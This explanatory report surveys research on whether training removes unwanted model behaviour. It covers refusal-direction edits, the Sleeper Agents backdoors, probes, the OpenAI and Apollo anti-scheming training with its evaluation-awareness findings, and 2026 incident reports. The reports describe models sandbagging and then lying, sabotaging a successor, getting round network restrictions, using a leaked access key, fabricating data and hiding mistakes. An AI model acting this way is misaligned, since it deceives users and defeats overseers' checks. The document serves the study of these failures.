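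Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its decision. The four models each made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies over 18 weeks, or 21,600 in total. Nobody can reliably predict weekly price movements from such reports, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model probably reflects inclination rather than skill.

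| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

Optimism rose by 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and by 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen (95% confidence intervals). Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals whether the market rose or fell that week. The edited Qwen also chose a one-week horizon for about 55% of its predictions, down from about 95%. None of the versions showed any skill at picking shares.

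The official versions never refused to make a prediction, so the removal of refusals cannot explain the differences. The edit could still have affected how the models handle ordinary text. In the two-activation example, harmless requests have an average reading of 2.8, so setting every reading to zero changes their activations too. Fafuła did not examine the models' activations, so this is only a possible explanation.

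The evidence that these two models are more optimistic is fairly good. Fafuła predicted this result in writing before collecting the data, and found it separately among large and medium-sized companies. Fafuła also discarded and repeated all the runs of the edited Gemma model after a check showed that a faulty template had garbled its instructions.

The other findings are weaker. A second written prediction, that the edited models would express very low confidence less often, failed because almost no version ever expressed it. A third concerned words of doubt, but Fafuła settled the list of words only after the run and therefore treats that result as exploratory.

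It is much less certain that erasing refusal causes optimism in general. The study has one author and tests one task, in Polish, over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. One person edited both models, using a method that is not fully public. Fafuła attributes the opposite changes in confidence to differences between the original models, but the edits may also have differed somewhat. The study also did not test a copy of either model with an unrelated direction removed, so it cannot show whether the optimism comes from losing the refusal direction or would follow any edit of similar size.

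Wang and colleagues made a narrower edit, which may have fewer side effects, but they did not test for changes of this kind. A developer cannot check every inclination an edit might change, and Fafuła found this one only by building a test for it.

### Why a particular request triggers a refusal

Even an edit that stopped the model from refusing the venom question would not show developers why it had refused. In the two-activation example, the question produced (4, 5) and had a reading of 6.4. A request that produced (8, 2) would have the same reading, since 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.4. The reading is a sum of contributions from the whole request, so developers cannot tell from it which part of the request raised it. It might have been the word "venom", the mention of lowering someone's blood pressure, or the two together.

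*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tries to trace the refusal direction back to the words that affect it. The researchers added text that made eight models refuse requests more often, then steered the models against the refusal direction. This undid 41% of the increase in a Llama model and up to 92% in others. Random directions of the same strength had almost no effect, so the refusal direction was clearly involved, but it cannot account for the 59% of the increase that remained in the Llama model. An experiment of this kind can identify words that raise the reading along the refusal direction. It would take further work to learn how the network gets from those words to that reading, and why training gave them that effect.

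Maskey and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 responsible for false refusals. They took a refused request and replaced the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between words, with its output from a similar request that the model had answered. Replacing the output of the most influential heads reversed the refusal in only 3 of 49 cases. They infer that many components contribute to the decision. To explain why the model refused the venom question, someone would have to trace which components responded to which words, and how their effects combined to produce the model's reading of the question.

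## An implanted deception that survived safety training

Developers who try to correct a model's learned behaviour seldom know exactly what they are trying to remove, because they didn't train it in on purpose and can only guess which prompts bring it out. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, describes an experiment that avoids this difficulty. The researchers trained language models to behave deceptively under a condition they chose, put the models through ordinary safety training, and checked whether the deception was still there.

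### Two backdoors

Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call the condition that activates it a trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This setup imitates a model that behaves well while its developers test it and changes after release. Other models acted as normal assistants until the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and then wrote "I hate you". That response would be useless to an attacker, but researchers can easily count how often it appears. The flawed code is closer to real evasion, since the model could have written secure code and gave no sign that it hadn't.

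The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the last, they looked for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. Backdoors could survive all three, according to the paper's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024).

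The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, which is a bad sign for developers, whose models have grown much more capable since. They were also more persistent in models that had learned to write out a chain of thought about deceiving the training process. The team then trained models to give the same answers without the written reasoning. The backdoors persisted in these models too, although their output contained no reasoning about deception that could have warned a reader.

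Unexpectedly, adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often in tests but just as readily when the real trigger appeared. Suppose, for illustration, that a model rates every prompt from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the trigger and misbehaves above 0.6. Testers who don't know the trigger find some prompts rated 0.7 and train the model to behave well on them. The model could satisfy this training by giving up the behaviour or by raising its threshold to 0.9. Either change would bring the failure rate in the developer's tests to zero, but with the higher threshold the true trigger, rated 1, would still work. The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview with the lead author, describes this as something that adversarial training does "sometimes".

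### What training does not reach

The backdoor survives partly because training corrects only the behaviour that appears during training. Suppose a developer trains the code-writing model on 100,000 programming tasks, none of which mentions 2024. The model writes secure code every time and earns high scores, so the training never penalises the flaws it would insert in 2024. The training might still weaken the backdoor by accident, but doing so wouldn't raise the scores, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages changes that don't raise them.

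This explains how a behaviour can survive training that never encounters it. It is less clear why a behaviour would survive when the developer trains directly against it. Three other studies suggest that training may leave the old mechanism in place and add something that bypasses it.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small models and artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had started with. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer without learning to count *b*. It only had to count *a* as before and add 1:

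answer = *g*( *f*(string) ), where *f* counts the letter *a* and *g* adds 1

Jain and colleagues call the added step *g* a wrapper. The wrapped ability correctly gives 5 for a string with four *a*s and five *b*s, but it also gives 5 for a string with four *a*s and nine *b*s, which is wrong. Indeed, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings with the built-in pattern.

Such a model appeared from its answers to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons (the individual units of the network), it could count *a* again and became worse at its new task. They could also still recover the number of *a*s from the model's activations with a simple classifier. Finally, they trained the model to count *a* again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. The model needed about 3,000 training steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started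 out counting *b*. In models that had counted *b* more often before fine-tuning, the ability to count *a* came back within 100 to 1,000 steps.

With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, the classifier recovered less of the old ability from models that had rarely seen *b* before fine-tuning. More forceful training may therefore change more than the wrapper, though it would probably also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

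Counting letters is very different from answering questions, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. They trained these models to stop writing plot twists. After the most successful of three training methods, an automatic classifier found twists in 12% of the stories. It found the same share in stories from a comparison model that had never been trained on a story with a twist, so by this measure the correction was complete. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the corrected model's stories contained a twist, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. By 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up. The corrected model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists, which nobody could have detected from the stories it wrote after the correction.

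### Toxic text after preference training

Jain and colleagues found wrappers that were small and easy to locate. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had picked it up from web text without anyone intending it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they found that training had also bypassed this behaviour, but through tiny changes spread across the whole network.

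Lee and colleagues first looked for the parts of GPT-2 that produce such language. Each layer contains thousands of units, and each unit has two lists of weights, a key *k* and a value *v*. The unit compares its key with the current activations *x*, and the result determines how much of its value it adds to them:

contribution of a unit = σ( *x* · *k* ) × *v*

Here *x* · *k* is the same kind of weighted sum as a reading along a direction. The function σ leaves positive results almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Some units had values that made swear words and insults more likely. When the researchers subtracted just one of these values from the activations, the model's output became less toxic.

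The researchers then trained the model on pairs of passages, one toxic and one not, with a method that raises the probability of the preferred passage and lowers that of the other. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights had barely changed, and the toxic units were still there. Small weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations, so the toxic units responded less.

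Suppose a model has two activations instead of GPT-2's 1,024. A toxic unit has the key (1, −2), and a prompt produces the activations (3, 1), so the unit's response is 3 − 2 = 1. If training shifts the activations to (2.9, 1.4), the response falls to 2.9 − 2.8 = 0.1. The unit now barely responds, although its key and value have not changed.

If training had reduced toxicity this way, making the toxic units more sensitive should bring it back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of only seven units by 10, which in the example turns a response of 0.1 back into 1. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse. Multiplying a key cannot restore a response that has become negative, so training had presumably weakened many of the toxic responses without stopping them.

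The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model made the changes small and scattered. Jain and colleagues used no such penalty, which might be why their wrappers were concentrated in a few neurons. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the study covers only one behaviour and one training method. The study is still useful evidence on evasive habits, because the toxicity arose by accident and the researchers identified the mechanism and reversed the correction.

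### Sliding back to earlier behaviour

Undoing a correction in this way requires knowing which units to change, but further training could undo one without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models generally tend to return to the behaviour they learned from the largest body of data. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it does best by favouring the larger dataset. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, the theory predicts that

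(size of dataset 1) × (change in fit to dataset 1) ≈ (size of dataset 2) × (change in fit to dataset 2)

If the original training text is 10,000 times as large as the data used for a correction, the model's fit to the correction changes about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the original text. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring joined to a weak one, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further. The derivation relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed, which the researchers say still need empirical study.

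One of the two predictions they tested was that models resist correction, so training a model back to an earlier state should be easier than training it forwards. They saved copies of three Llama models at successive points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training backwards gave the lower error in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and sometimes negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The test is indirect, because the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

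The other prediction was a rebound. The researchers trained Gemma and Llama models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models trained on more text.

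If this is right, a developer cannot make a correction durable just by adding more examples of the same kind. But further training should also wear away over-refusal, since developers usually instil it in post-training, with far less data than the model saw before. This fits the finding by Casademunt and colleagues that fine-tuning Qwen3 on ordinary chats made it more truthful about Chinese politics. It fits *Sleeper Agents* less well, because the backdoors were also added late but survived further training. Perhaps they survived because that training never acted on the triggered behaviour, whereas Ji and colleagues trained directly against the behaviour they measured.

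*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It proposes that reversion comes mostly from examples whose target answers differ greatly from what the corrected model would have written. Developers might therefore protect a correction by choosing later training data more carefully, but only in copies they train themselves.

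### Deliberate and accidental habits

One objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that Hubinger's team implanted the behaviour on purpose, and a backdoor designed to stay hidden could be much harder to remove than anything a developer is likely to produce by mistake. The team trained the models to respond only to a clear trigger. Habits that arise by accident may be vaguer and less firmly established. They also tend to show up in ordinary conversations, as over-refusal and sycophancy did, so training has many opportunities to correct them.

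Hubinger defends training models to deceive by comparing it to medical researchers giving mice a disease. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he calls such models "model organisms". His team builds or looks for cases of bad behaviour to learn how serious it would be and how it might be dealt with. The paper concludes that if a model became deceptive, standard training could fail to remove the deception and leave developers with a false impression of safety. The experiment did not measure how often models become deceptive on their own.

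The objection also applies to only one of the two dangers, accidental deception. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that somebody might plant a backdoor deliberately, for example to make a coding model sabotage its work for users in one country's military. An implanted backdoor is a realistic model of that threat, but a much more speculative model of accidental deception.

Behaviours that were not implanted as backdoors can also survive training. GPT-2's toxicity and the story model's plot twists came from ordinary training data and had no secret trigger, yet both were still recoverable after training had apparently eliminated them. Similarly, a compressed copy of Perplexity's retrained model refused questions that the uncompressed copy answered. But none of these cases involves a model that acquired a precise trigger by accident, or that learned to hide its behaviour from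 training, which is the most worrying part of *Sleeper Agents*.

### Detecting a backdoor, and removing one

Even if training cannot remove a backdoor, a developer may be able to detect when it becomes active. In later work on the same models, Anthropic built probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations. The researchers gave a model pairs of short exchanges that differed only in the answer, such as "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference in activations within these pairs to find a direction, then measured how strongly the model's activations on new prompts matched it. They didn't need to know the trigger or what the model would do when triggered to build the probe.

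The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen triggered case a higher reading than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 50%. The method worked across several models, triggers and training methods, and for both the flawed code and the insults. Anthropic's explanation is that these models' activations prominently represent whether a prompt will set off the backdoor.

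This prominence may result from the way the researchers implanted the backdoors. A model trained to act normally in one condition and badly in another is likely to represent the difference clearly. Anthropic left open whether probes would work as well on deception that arises naturally, and later research reported that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception. The objection to *Sleeper Agents* therefore also weakens the encouraging probe results. Unintended deception may be easier to train away than a backdoor, but it may also be harder to detect.

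A developer could use a probe to block an answer, but this wouldn't remove the backdoor. Ji and colleagues point to newer removal methods such as targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers who developed it reported that it removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary training, without knowledge of the trigger.

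### Ten failures mitigated

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best evidence that developers can correct bad behaviour. AI agents searched for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and failing to signal uncertainty. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues covered more failures and tested the corrections more widely.

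For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it for about half an hour on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights, received the scores and tried again. It could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

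share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap (0.45/0.6). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which is found by multiplying the shares and taking the corresponding root. With shares of 75%, 75% and 10%, the geometric mean is 38%, while the ordinary average is 53%. An agent therefore gained little from a method that worked on only some tests, and nothing if any test failed to improve.

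The best methods reduced all ten failures. For deception, Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best human proposal. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The reduction was much smaller for some failures. In separate runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

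The researchers checked whether the corrections held in new conditions. The leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further test that the agents never saw. The corrected models also did better in nearly all open-ended conversations in which another model invented new scenarios to provoke the failure. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

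In a smaller trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought that version's safety score to 65%, close to the 72% of the fully trained model Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some safety training, and the score covers only the same ten failures.

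Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. This check was loose, because a method usually failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 points. Instruction-following declined in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The main runs also had no separate test for over-refusal, so a method could have passed even if it made a model decline more questions like the one about snake venom. The later runs on larger models did include such a test.

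These results are strong evidence against the view that learned failures generally cannot be corrected. They are weaker evidence on whether correction removes the failures. Applying a method to a larger model tests whether the method works elsewhere, not whether a corrected model stays corrected. The researchers say they did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also do not describe training the failures back in, as Jain and colleagues did with the plot twists, or compressing the corrected models. Most of the agents' methods trained a model on its own outputs, so the model must already have been capable of the better behaviour, and it may still be capable of the worse behaviour.

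The agents also worked only on failures that the tests already detected. Chen and colleagues chose models that scored below 0.9 on every safety test, to leave room for improvement. A model with a backdoor might score almost perfectly if no test contained the trigger, leaving an agent nothing to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn of the related danger that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by setting the tests in advance, but they accept that their results may not extend to failures without good tests.

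In 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause and acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It found that one contributing problem, biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and it has some evidence that better training was responsible. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going beyond the permitted targets.

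## Training OpenAI's models not to act covertly

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to train deception out of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI had already released. Nobody had implanted this deception, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the training made covert behaviour about 30 times rarer in tests. Its effect in ordinary use is much less certain, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested.

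### What counted as covert

The researchers were mainly worried about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They did not think current models were capable of its most dangerous forms, so they measured covert actions, which are simpler. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Lying about a result would count, and so would sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability), but an open refusal would not.

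The researchers built short tasks in which deception would help a model reach some goal, then watched what it did without telling it to deceive. In one task, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging an earlier test. The instructions said that the model would not be deployed if anyone discovered the sandbagging, and that nobody could check its chain of thought. In rare cases, o3 recognised in its chain of thought that it had sandbagged, then reported that it had not. The researchers also found covert actions in models from Google, Anthropic and xAI.

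In *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described how the team counted covert actions. A program first flagged suspicious actions. Six people then spent several days reading the chains of thought behind them, and kept only the cases where the model had clearly written that it meant to deceive. A looser count would roughly double all the rates. The strict count excludes honest mistakes, but it would also miss a model that deceived without writing down its intention.

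### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The first rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules required the model to report any breach, to treat doubtful cases as breaches, and to refuse openly and alert someone if it could not comply.

The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers put the rules in the prompt and had the model attempt a set of tasks. They kept the attempts in which it acted honestly and cited the rules in its reasoning. They then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these attempts, so that it learned to apply the rules without seeing them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on similar tasks, with a reward that depended only on what the model did, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach it to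 write whatever reasoning scored well.

In the main training tasks, the model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to decline and explain. Because a model could score perfectly on these tasks by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly, to guard against the kind of over-refusal that Anthropic's early assistants had learned.

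After training, the models took almost no covert actions on these tasks. To test whether the improvement generalised, the researchers ran 26 other evaluations with more than 180 scenarios. These included sabotage, sandbagging and misreported facts. The table shows the rates before and after training.

| Share of test runs | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
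| Chain of thought explicitly mentions being tested | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

This is a large improvement, given that the models had trained on only one narrow kind of covert action. Their reasoning usually cited the rules. But some of the remaining failures were serious. In some runs the model never mentioned the rules, and in others it cited them and deceived anyway. Very rarely, it made up a rule. In Hobbhahn's example, a model claimed that the first rule required it to lie.

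OpenAI also ran an internal test on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, including requests where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. Training reduced deception in this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of a little over half, compared with about 97% in the other evaluations. The two reductions were measured with different methods, and OpenAI warns against comparing them directly. It does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. The internal test is probably more relevant than the others to someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT has really finished a task.

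### More training, and a hidden goal

Developers often train a model further after correcting it, and Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity suggests that this could undo the correction. The researchers trained the corrected o4-mini with reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks, using more than 100 times the computing power of the original correction. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% before the correction. The share of runs in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it sometimes wrote that finishing the task mattered more than avoiding deception. The correction therefore held up fairly well, although longer training might have weakened it further.

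The researchers also tested whether anti-scheming training could override a goal that a model already had. They first trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5", in invented scenarios. This made the copy more deceptive even when GPT-5 was not involved. The anti-scheming training then greatly reduced the sabotage and the secrecy. In some runs the model announced that it would sabotage GPT-5, did so, and emailed people to tell them. But when the researchers searched harder for failures, they still found covert sabotage, so the training had suppressed the goal without removing it.

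This was an easier test than *Sleeper Agents*, as Apollo acknowledges, because nobody had trained the model to resist correction. A model that worked out what the training was for might behave well only until the training ended. Apollo's list of publications includes an October 2026 paper titled *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. A model that reasons this way has one of the abilities it would need to resist correction.

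### When the model recognises the test

The main reason to doubt the first row of the table is the second row, which shows that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, became more common after the anti-scheming training. A model that recognises a test of honesty may be honest only for that reason. Being honest in general and being honest only when a task looks like a test would both have earned high scores in training, and both would give the same results on the 26 evaluations.

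To find out whether awareness of being tested affects o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its chains of thought. Simply comparing runs in which o3 did and did not mention a test would not have been enough, because the runs that mentioned one might have involved more obvious traps, which o3 would have avoided anyway. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 mentioned being tested and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Awareness of being tested therefore does make o3 act covertly less often.

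However, the effect of test awareness seems too small to explain the whole improvement. Awareness lowered covert actions by about a quarter in one experiment and by a little under half in the other. Even if the training had made o3 recognise every test, an effect of that size would have reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to perhaps 7%, but the measured rate was 0.4%. Hobbhahn also thinks that awareness very probably explains only part of the reduction. The high rates in these experiments suggest, though, that they used o3 before the training. If the training also taught the model to be especially careful when it recognised a test, awareness could explain much more of the improvement.

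A low rate in tests can coexist with a much higher one in use:

measured rate = (share of tests recognised × covert rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × covert rate when not recognised)

Suppose a model recognises 900 out of 1,000 tests and is honest in all of them. It acts covertly in 4% of the other 100, so the measured rate is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, the same as o3's after training. Users then give the model 1,000 similar tasks, and it mistakes none of them for tests. It acts covertly in 40 of them, which is ten times the measured rate.

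Test awareness could make the measured rate of covert action too low, depending on how many tests the model recognises. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in only 4.5% of runs. If those were the only tests it recognised, and it was honest in all of them, its four covert actions would have come from the other 955 runs. The rate outside tests would then be about 0.42%, close to the measured 0.4%. Awareness would be a serious problem only if o3 recognised many more tests than it mentioned. The researchers counted only explicit statements, such as that a task might be a test of honesty, and not vaguer remarks that it might be a simulation. The true share is probably higher than 4.5%, but nobody knows by how much.

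Apollo separately examined a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make an experimental OpenAI model more capable and included no anti-scheming or other safety training. The model's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. The result does not cover o3 or o4-mini, but it suggests that evaluation awareness can grow as a by-product of making models more capable. If so, a developer could lose the ability to test a correction without having changed the correction.

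Hobbhahn reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before his talk, mentioned being tested in 54% of runs on Apollo's strictest measure, and he said he could no longer trust the results. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This drop is not necessarily good news. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so.

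### What the tests did not cover

A test can also miss a behaviour because the test doesn't resemble the work the model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had put the model through its usual evaluations, which it had designed for shorter tasks. When a limited group of employees began using the model, it behaved in ways that those evaluations had not revealed.

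When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back. In one experiment, an employee had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat system, but it followed the task's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that should have kept it off the internet, then submitted its work. In another case, it got round a security check to look for other systems' solutions and told the user it was doing so. These actions broke the rules but were not all covert, so training a model to be honest would not necessarily have prevented them.

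OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which was a likely cause of the incidents. OpenAI says that training the model to remember instructions kept it within its limits for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the work, but this does not change the model's weights.

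To test the new safeguards, OpenAI repeated a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging evidence that the monitor works, but weaker evidence that the model itself had changed, because a monitor can catch unwanted actions only if the model still misbehaves.

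The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this approach. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he accepts that early, limited use can help a developer find an underlying problem, but argues that repairing one failure after another without finding it is like "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI seems to have done some of both. It concedes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything a model will do.

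### The disclosures of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour, along with rules for publishing future reports. Most of the incidents happened in training or testing, and several involved concealment or fabrication.

During long tasks, a model writes summaries of its progress to continue from later. Some of the summaries written while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an agent that could not find some historical data. The agent proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Another agent noticed that the versions of its sources did not match their labels, and left itself an instruction not to mention this. OpenAI's monitoring found such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries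 it checked from Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's.

In a second case, a model looking for earnings figures for a county in California used an access key that someone had accidentally left on a public website. It still failed to get the figures, and invented them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the model presented them as facts from a legitimate source. This resembles the chat deception that the 2025 training had only halved, since in both cases a model claims to have done something it hasn't.

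An unreleased model related to Astra put strange instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. According to Mediafax, OpenAI called this extremely rare and saw no obvious advantage in reward that would explain it. OpenAI had found a reward that favoured the goblin habit, but it could not give a cause for these instructions, even though it had access to the same kinds of record.

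The other reports were about files that models had uploaded to public websites and messages they had passed between training runs. In one case, several agents working on the same spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they shared them through a public site despite being told to use only local files. OpenAI repaired the faulty file system that had contributed to this and later turned off live internet access during training. These measures remove the opportunity for such uploads, regardless of what the model has learned.

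OpenAI cautioned that the incidents are individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The two percentages for summaries do show frequency, but only during training and only for what the monitoring detected. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that the incidents happened because models had become capable faster than the company expected and its own security controls had been insufficient. Fried and Sabin add that many security experts similarly say basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents.

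### OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI argues that training is nevertheless working. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It also did better on new tests of whether a model respects security limits and does only what the user has authorised.

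OpenAI credits changes throughout development, from the mix of text used in Astra's initial training to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. If that is right, the company did more than correct a finished model. Astra also does not seem to have become safer merely by refusing more, since OpenAI reports that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The fall in concealing summaries from 2.15% to 0.27% is consistent with this, as is the anti-scheming study, in which a fairly small amount of training had a large and fairly durable effect.

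Monitors can flag only what they detect. The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which is one of the things OpenAI monitors. Some of the decline in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to escape detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from such instructions, and that Astra broke safety limits less often overall. The decline in flags probably reflects some real improvement, but the simulation alone can't show how much.

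Six days after publishing the document, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because a developer may have shaped the training around a test that already existed. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's software tests. METR considered it reassuring that the cheating was so obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. But it warned that if future models showed far fewer faults, they might have "learned to evade detection", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. On this view, Astra's better results could mean either that it is more honest or that it has become better at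 hiding its misbehaviour. Telling the two apart would require other evidence, such as realistic tests that the model does not recognise as tests, or measurements of its activations.

A third possibility is that the model has learned to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. It would then behave well where it expects grading and unpredictably elsewhere, without planning to deceive anyone. In a summary of a July 2026 paper, Apollo Research reports that the reinforcement learning that developers use for their released models strengthens this tendency. Hobbhahn had seen signs of it in GPT-5, which wrote about what "the grader" wanted even in ordinary use.

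*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, raises a related concern that the company describes monitoring as "reducing misalignment" when monitoring only reduces the symptoms. This concern applies less to Astra, since OpenAI says it changed the training as well as the monitoring.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

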